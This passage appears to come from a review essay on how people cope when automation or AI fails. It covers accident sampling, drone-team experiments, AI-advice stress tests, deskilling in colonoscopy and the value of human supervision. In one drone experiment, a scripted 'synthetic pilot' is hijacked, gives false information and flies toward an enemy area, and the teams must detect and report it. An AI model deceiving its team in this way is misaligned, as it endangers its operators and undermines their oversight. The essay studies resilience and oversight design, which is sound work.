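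The same omission affects the argument about strategy. Suppose the crew changed strategy in three of the 10 accidents that began with automation and did not in the other seven. Whether this favours changing strategy depends on how many of all 1,000 crews did so. If 30% did, the accident rate was 1% in both groups, and changing made no difference. If 60% did, the rate was 0.5% for crews that changed and 1.75% for those that did not. An analyst cannot tell these possibilities apart without information about the 990 safe flights.

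In *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation*, a report for the FAA, Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj (2023) analysed 14 accidents in which the crew prevented the worst outcome, including Qantas 72. They found that pilots recognised when and how to depart from standard procedures, and solved new problems by trial and error. The second pilot also contributed by sharing the workload and helping to monitor the aircraft.

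Choosing rescued flights creates the opposite bias, because crews that improvised and died are missing from the 14 cases. The sample therefore cannot show how often improvisation works. Most of these accidents also began with damage to an engine or the aircraft's structure, so they provide limited evidence about automation that misbehaves.

Sarter and colleagues partly address the first problem by comparing similar emergencies with different outcomes, including five accidents in which both engines lost power. But the crews' actions were not the only difference between the flights. Pilots have more options, for example, if they lose power near a long runway than if they lose it over a city.

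Sarter and colleagues also call for data on resilient behaviour in daily airline operations, because pilots handle a great deal of variation that never becomes an incident. They want similar data on flights with a single pilot or a reduced crew. The earlier Lion Air flight illustrates why crew size matters, since one of the people who helped would not normally have been in the cockpit.

A NASA team that included Steven Geuther and Ersin Ancel studied more than 400 reports from 2015 of minor incidents that ended well, to learn what had prevented an accident. Pilots submit these reports voluntarily and may not report a problem they solved easily or an error they never noticed. Researchers can therefore use the reports to identify strategies that work, but not to measure how often crews use them.

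Flight recorders can help researchers count events, because they capture those that nobody reports, but they do not show which strategies a crew considered or why it chose one. To test Feigh and Pritchett's argument on real flights, researchers would need recorder data for every instance of a particular automation fault, and interviews soon afterward about what each crew noticed and which alternatives it had.

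Counting even a few similar cases can change what an accident seems to show. The ATSB's investigation of Qantas 72 found two other flights on which a data unit had malfunctioned in a similar way, and neither aircraft pitched down. The fault therefore led to a pitch-down in one of the three known cases, whereas the accident alone might suggest that it always does.

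## Drone teams and AI users when the machine partner fails

Unlike accident files, experiments also record people who cope when the machine fails. Researchers have deliberately caused such failures for teams flying a simulated drone and for people taking advice from an AI.

### Drone teams with a synthetic pilot

In *Dynamical Measurement of Team Resilience* (2023), Grimm, Gorman and colleagues report two experiments in which three-member teams used a drone to photograph targets on the ground. A navigator planned the route, a pilot controlled the drone's altitude, speed and heading, and a photographer took the pictures. They communicated by text message. Each mission lasted 40 minutes and included 11 to 20 targets.

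A trained experimenter played the pilot from a script, imitating the limited communication skills of a real software agent. The navigator and photographer believed the pilot was an AI. This setup let the researchers make the pilot fail in the same ways for every team.

The first experiment had 22 teams and the second had 30. The researchers distinguished automation failures, which took away information or controls, from autonomy failures, in which the agent misunderstood its teammates or acted too early. They also introduced more complex problems.

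| Failure | What went wrong | What the team had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | The pilot or photographer lost information such as altitude, airspeed or distance to the target | Get the information from teammates |
| Autonomy: comprehension | The pilot misread target information or kept asking for it again | Notice the problem and resend the information |
| Autonomy: anticipation | The pilot left for the next target before the photographer had a good picture | Tell the pilot to go back |
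| Communication cut | The photographer's messages no longer reached the pilot, who did not know this | Relay messages through the navigator |
| Power failure | The team's screens went dark one after another | Pass on information before the screens failed |
| Cyberattack | The pilot gave false information and flew towards an enemy area | Report the pilot to an intelligence officer |

Most of these failures required a change of strategy. For example, a photographer who normally read the distance to the target from a screen had to ask for it instead.

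### Measuring how quickly a team reorganises

Every second, the simulator recorded the state of 39 parts of the system, including messages, controls and the drone itself. The researchers then measured how varied these states were over a moving window of two minutes, using entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p*<sub>i</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *p*<sub>i</sub>

Here *p*<sub>i</sub> is the share of the window that the system spent in state *i*. A system that stays in one state has an entropy of 0. Entropy rises to 2 if the system divides its time equally among four states, and to 4 if it divides its time equally among 16.

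Grimm and colleagues treat a rise in entropy as a sign that the team is reorganising. For each failure, they timed how long the team's entropy took to reach an extreme level, to peak, and to leave the extreme range for the last time. They call these relaxation times. Short times mean the team responded, adapted and settled quickly.

Teams reorganised more during failures than during routine flight, but the better teams did not reorganise more than the weaker ones. This is unsurprising, because entropy measures variety, not whether the changes help. A team that panics and tries one thing after another can show as much entropy as a team that works through a good plan.

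Speed was more closely linked to performance. During autonomy failures in the first experiment, teams whose drone settled sooner also needed less time at the target to get their picture. The correlations were about −0.32 to −0.33, so speed accounted for roughly a tenth of the variation in that time. In the cyberattack, teams whose drone reorganised sooner had better scores for the whole mission, with correlations of about −0.44 to −0.53.

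These results are not entirely consistent. During automation failures in the first experiment, teams that reorganised more slowly were slightly more likely to get the photograph. Of the 192 correlations the researchers calculated in that experiment, 32 were significant, compared with about ten expected by chance if there were no real relationships. However, many of the 32 overlap because the three relaxation times are closely related. The drone's movements also affect both how soon it settles and how long it spends at a target, so these two measures may partly reflect the same thing.

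Grimm and colleagues also calculated a resilience score by subtracting a team's efficiency on the target affected by the failure from its efficiency on the next one. One team's efficiency went from 938 to 974, for a score of 36. Another's went from 622 to 935, for a score of 313. The second team scored higher because the failure hurt it more and it then recovered. A team with an efficiency of 400 on both targets would score 0, close to the first team's score, although it did badly throughout.

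The researchers therefore also classified teams by how well they did on each target. Twenty-nine teams did well on both, 19 did badly on both, and nine recovered after a poor start. These counts add up to 57, although only 52 teams took part, so they are a rough guide at best.

In the second experiment, ten teams learned to exchange information promptly, and ten others learned that the synthetic pilot was imperfect and that they should be persistent with it. The researchers expected the link between speed and performance to be stronger for automation failures in the first group and for autonomy failures in the second. The results were mixed. For example, the teams trained to be persistent showed the link for automation failures instead.

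All the teams divided the work in the same way, so the experiments show how people adapt within that division but not whether a different one would have helped them. An experimenter following a script is also only a stand-in for an AI, and today's models interpret messages far better than the agent the experimenter imitated.

### A stress test for people who use AI advice

*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) proposes a way to measure how much of a person's performance survives when an AI's advice gets worse. A researcher first chooses a function to protect, such as the accuracy of a diagnosis. They measure a baseline, introduce a specific disturbance in the quality of the AI's advice, and track performance over a set period. They also record how people used the advice and how well people performed when it was good.

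Liu applied the method to data from five earlier studies with 1,074 participants. One was a 30-trial chess experiment in which one group's AI fell from 80% to 20% accuracy after trial 20. Participants chose a good move 69.6% of the time in trials 11 to 20, 20.8% in trials 21 to 25, and 32.8% in trials 26 to 30.

To calculate their resilience, Liu divides each later result by the baseline:

0.208 ÷ 0.696 = 0.299

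0.328 ÷ 0.696 = 0.471

The participants had therefore lost 0.701 of their baseline performance in the first five trials after the change and 0.529 in the next five. The resilience score is 1 minus the average loss:

1 − (0.701 + 0.529) ÷ 2 = 0.385

Participants kept about 39% of their earlier performance over the ten trials. The partial recovery suggests that some of them started using the AI differently, but only 8% of those whose baseline was high enough to score individually returned to at least 90% of it. The moves they chose before seeing the advice did not get noticeably worse, so the loss came from the advice rather than harder positions or tiredness.

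The score depends heavily on the baseline. In the chess experiment, the baseline included the benefit of a good AI, which every participant lost when the AI failed. A participant who would choose 45% of moves correctly alone would score 0.65 by ignoring the AI as soon as it failed, even though this might be the best available strategy. Liu's method also allows unaided performance as the baseline, which would separate the loss of good advice from the harm done by bad advice.

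### Why appropriate reliance is not enough

When an AI is wrong only occasionally, Liu instead compares people's answers before and after they see the wrong advice. In a study of art judgments, accuracy on these cases fell from 51% to 34%. In a dermatology study, whose participants averaged more than 15 years' experience in the field, accuracy fell from 51% to 44%.

Researchers describe reliance as appropriate when people accept correct advice and reject wrong advice. Appropriate reliance helps explain performance but does not measure it. Suppose the AI is wrong in ten cases. One person answers four correctly alone and keeps all four answers after seeing the advice. Another answers eight correctly alone but switches to the AI's wrong answer on two of them. The first person relied on the AI more appropriately, but the second finishes with six correct answers while the first has four.

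People can also protect themselves from bad advice by ignoring all advice from the AI. In the art study, participants who did better when the AI was wrong tended to do worse when it was right (correlation of −0.42). Liu therefore wants researchers to also report how people perform when the advice is good, so that a design does not look resilient just because people stop using the AI.

Better self-knowledge does not guarantee better performance either. In a study of logical reasoning, a tutorial helped people who had misjudged their performance to judge it more accurately. Their accuracy on the reasoning problems when the AI misled them hardly changed, although the true change could be several percentage points in either direction.

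In a study of trip planning, people answered before and after seeing an AI's advice. When the AI was wrong, average accuracy ranged from 21% to 72% across six versions of the task. Most of this difference existed before people saw the advice, so a researcher who recorded only the final answers could mistake a hard task for a lack of resilience.

Liu developed the method while examining these data sets, so it still needs a test on new data. The art and dermatology studies gave each person only five wrong recommendations, which is too few to rank individuals reliably. The method may be most useful for comparing two interfaces, by having similar people use each one through the same decline in the AI's quality.

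### Scattered errors in capable models

Early expert systems often failed on kinds of problems their designers had left out. Current AI models are much more capable, but still occasionally make mistakes on tasks most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions of this kind, including how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.

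The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and closely related versions of a question, their average fell to 86%. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4% (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). All five could find the right answers when given several tries at each question, so their remaining failures came mostly from using an ability inconsistently rather than lacking it completely.

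Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one model in an earlier group got wrong, so the error rates are probably higher than they would be on a random sample of easy questions.

Even so, this pattern of errors makes an AI hard to supervise. An autopilot's manual can list the conditions in which pilots should not use it, but nobody can write such a list for an AI that answers one question correctly and fails on a slightly different version. People also tend to assume that anyone who can do a hard task can do an easy one. A person who can prove a theorem can count mugs, so a supervisor may see little reason to check whether an AI that proves theorems has counted them correctly.

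An AI might give 1,000 answers, of which 30 are wrong. If 24 of the mistakes are in a recognisable group of 100 answers, the supervisor can find most of them by checking that group. If the mistakes are scattered at random, checking 100 answers will find an average of three, and the supervisor would have to check 800 to find 24, so the AI would save very little work. The supervisor would also have to stay alert through long runs of correct answers, which Bainbridge's evidence on monitoring suggests people do badly.

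The errors in current models are partly predictable. Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in Kelly and colleagues' test, so a supervisor could concentrate on answers that depend on pictures, but would still not know which of those to doubt.

A second AI may not help much if it makes the same mistakes. In another visual test, *HumanSightBench* (2026), every model failed on 62% of the counting questions. A team whose members all consult similar models could get the same wrong answer and take their agreement as confirmation.

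### Endoscopists after AI

Bainbridge's warning about lost practice may also apply to doctors who use AI during colonoscopies. The AI marks possible growths on the video from inside the bowel. A common measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer).

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) compared colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, before and after the centres introduced it. The detection rate in these unaided procedures fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, with a 95% confidence interval for the fall of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points (HMP Global Learning Network). The study covered 1,443 unaided procedures by 19 doctors (Sánchez, 2026, *Augmentation or erosion?*).

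The Hospitalist reports that after the centres introduced AI, they decided at random which colonoscopies would use it. This should have stopped doctors from saving the AI for difficult patients. But nobody randomly assigned doctors to use AI or go without it for the whole period, so other changes at the centres could explain the fall. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, cautions against concluding that AI alone caused the fall.

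The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. To their surprise, it was larger at centres that had started with higher detection rates. This could mean that skilled doctors are vulnerable too, but chance alone would also tend to produce this pattern, because a centre with an unusually good period is likely to do less well in the next one even if nobody's skill changes.

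Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, suggested that overreliance on AI was partly responsible, as Rogelberg (2025) reported in *Fortune*. The detection rate cannot show whether the doctors had lost some of their skill or had come to wait for the AI to point things out. Practice without AI might restore a lost skill, while a reminder might quickly correct a habit.

A later Norwegian trial found no such fall. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI. Working without AI, the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 29.7% of colonoscopies before the period of AI use and in 30.0% after it.

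The Norwegian trial had no comparison group either. Seven of the 13 doctors were fairly inexperienced, so improvement from ordinary practice over many months could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of these seven performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase.

The two studies do not necessarily contradict each other. The Norwegian results are compatible with anything from a fall of roughly 4 percentage points to a rise of roughly 2, calculated from Pedersen and colleagues' confidence interval. A fall of 2 to 4 points would fit both studies, although they counted different kinds of growths.

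Even if the Polish estimate is right, doctors might still find more growths overall. In two randomised trials that Sánchez describes, AI raised the adenoma detection rate by about 9 and 14 points while doctors were using it. If AI adds 9 points when it is on and doctors do 6 points worse when it is off, detection improves as long as AI is on for more than 40% of colonoscopies. The benefit may be smaller in ordinary practice. In Norway, the inexperienced doctors found more growths with AI but the experienced ones did not.

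### Heuristics for joint activity

*Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) offers designers 14 rules of thumb for technology that shares work with people. The rules add to the usual advice on making technology easy to use, and cover five functions that a team has to perform.

| Function | What the design should do |
|---|---|
| Event detection | Make signals easy to notice and tell apart; arrange data so that events form visible patterns |
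| Sensemaking | Match the display to the complexity of the situation; show data in context |
| Adaptability | Interrupt and direct people no more than necessary; defer to people; let people vary how much they do |
| Perspective-shifting | Show the big picture together with the details; make it easy to move between views |
| Coordination | Explain how the automation works in general and why it made this decision; make its modes clear and its behaviour predictable; reveal when it no longer fits the situation |

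The advice on adaptability is closest to Feigh and Pritchett's argument. Jalaeian and colleagues say a person should be able to increase or reduce their part in the work as quickly as the situation requires. The person's other work should leave time for this, and they should be able to manage the task without full use of the automation if necessary.

The last item in the table covers automation that cannot detect its own mistakes. A display can still help people see them by showing the automation's assessment of the situation next to other information. For the drone teams, a map showing both the planned route and the drone's actual path might have exposed the hijacked pilot sooner.

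The heuristics came from a review of 120 articles. Eight practitioners then used an early version to evaluate five designs, and the researchers revised it based on their comments. Thirteen others each used the new version to rate two technologies on a scale from "clearly violated" to "clearly applied", which led to another revision.

This process tested only whether practitioners could understand and use the heuristics. Jalaeian and colleagues say that whether the resulting designs work better still needs empirical evaluation. Liu's stress test could provide that evaluation by comparing an interface that follows the heuristics with one that does not when the same AI fails.

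Some of the advice may also conflict in practice. An AI that interrupts people as little as possible may be slow to get their attention in an emergency. Deferring to people only helps if they are likely to make a better decision than the machine.

### When better AI makes human rescue unnecessary

People do not always make better decisions than the machine. In *FlowBench* (2026), a test of spatial judgement, people correctly answered 71% of the questions that required comparing distances with a threshold, and GPT-6 Astra got 86% right. People and models answered different sets of questions, so the comparison is only approximate. Even so, a person who changed the model's distance judgements could easily make them worse.

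Medicine provides similar evidence. In a randomised trial described by Sánchez, doctors with access to GPT-4, now an old model, scored 76% on written diagnostic cases, and those without it scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In another trial, an automated system screened for diabetic eye disease without a specialist's review and met the standards its developers had agreed in advance with US regulators.

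A simple calculation shows how a good supervisor can become a liability as AI improves. If the AI is wrong in a share *e* of cases, the supervisor corrects a share *h* of these errors, and also wrongly overrides a share *f* of the correct answers, then

change in accuracy = *e* × *h* − (1 − *e*) × *f*

A supervisor who corrects half of an AI's errors but wrongly overrides 1% of its correct answers would raise accuracy by about 0.5 percentage points if the AI were wrong 3% of the time. If the AI improved until it was wrong only 0.5% of the time, the same supervisor would lower accuracy by about 0.7 points.

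The calculation weights all mistakes equally. If a wrong override only leads to an extra test, while an uncorrected AI error can kill someone, the supervisor may still be worth having. In the second case, the supervisor is worth having if an AI error does more than about four times as much harm as a wrong override.

AI is also improving quickly. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports that leading models made significant progress on the test in six months. If this continues, many of the errors people now have to catch will disappear.

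In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) doubt that technological progress will remove the need for people in a crisis. They argue that power grids, transport and other essential services depend on one another in ways that will always produce surprises. They accept full automation for tasks that people are too slow to do, such as balancing a power grid within milliseconds, but they want people to set the goals and limits within which AI works in a crisis.

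Sharma and Pursiainen present an argument without new data, and they acknowledge that stress and too much information make people's judgement worse too. A situation that is new to the AI is often also new to the supervisor, so the assumption that people would handle it better needs to be tested.

A fair test would compare the AI alone, people alone and the two together on the same cases. It would need to include many unusual cases and measure how much harm each mistake does. The people in the test should have time to act and recent practice working without the AI. Otherwise, the comparison would measure the effects of a poor division of work instead of the value of human judgement.

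Such a test needs many unusual cases. If an AI handles 3,000 of them without a serious failure, its true failure rate in cases like these is probably below 0.1%, using the standard 95% confidence limit. After 30 cases without one, the rate could still be as high as about 10%. People who did not develop the AI should choose the cases and keep adding new ones after development ends. Otherwise, the test may only show that the AI is robust to problems its developers already knew about.
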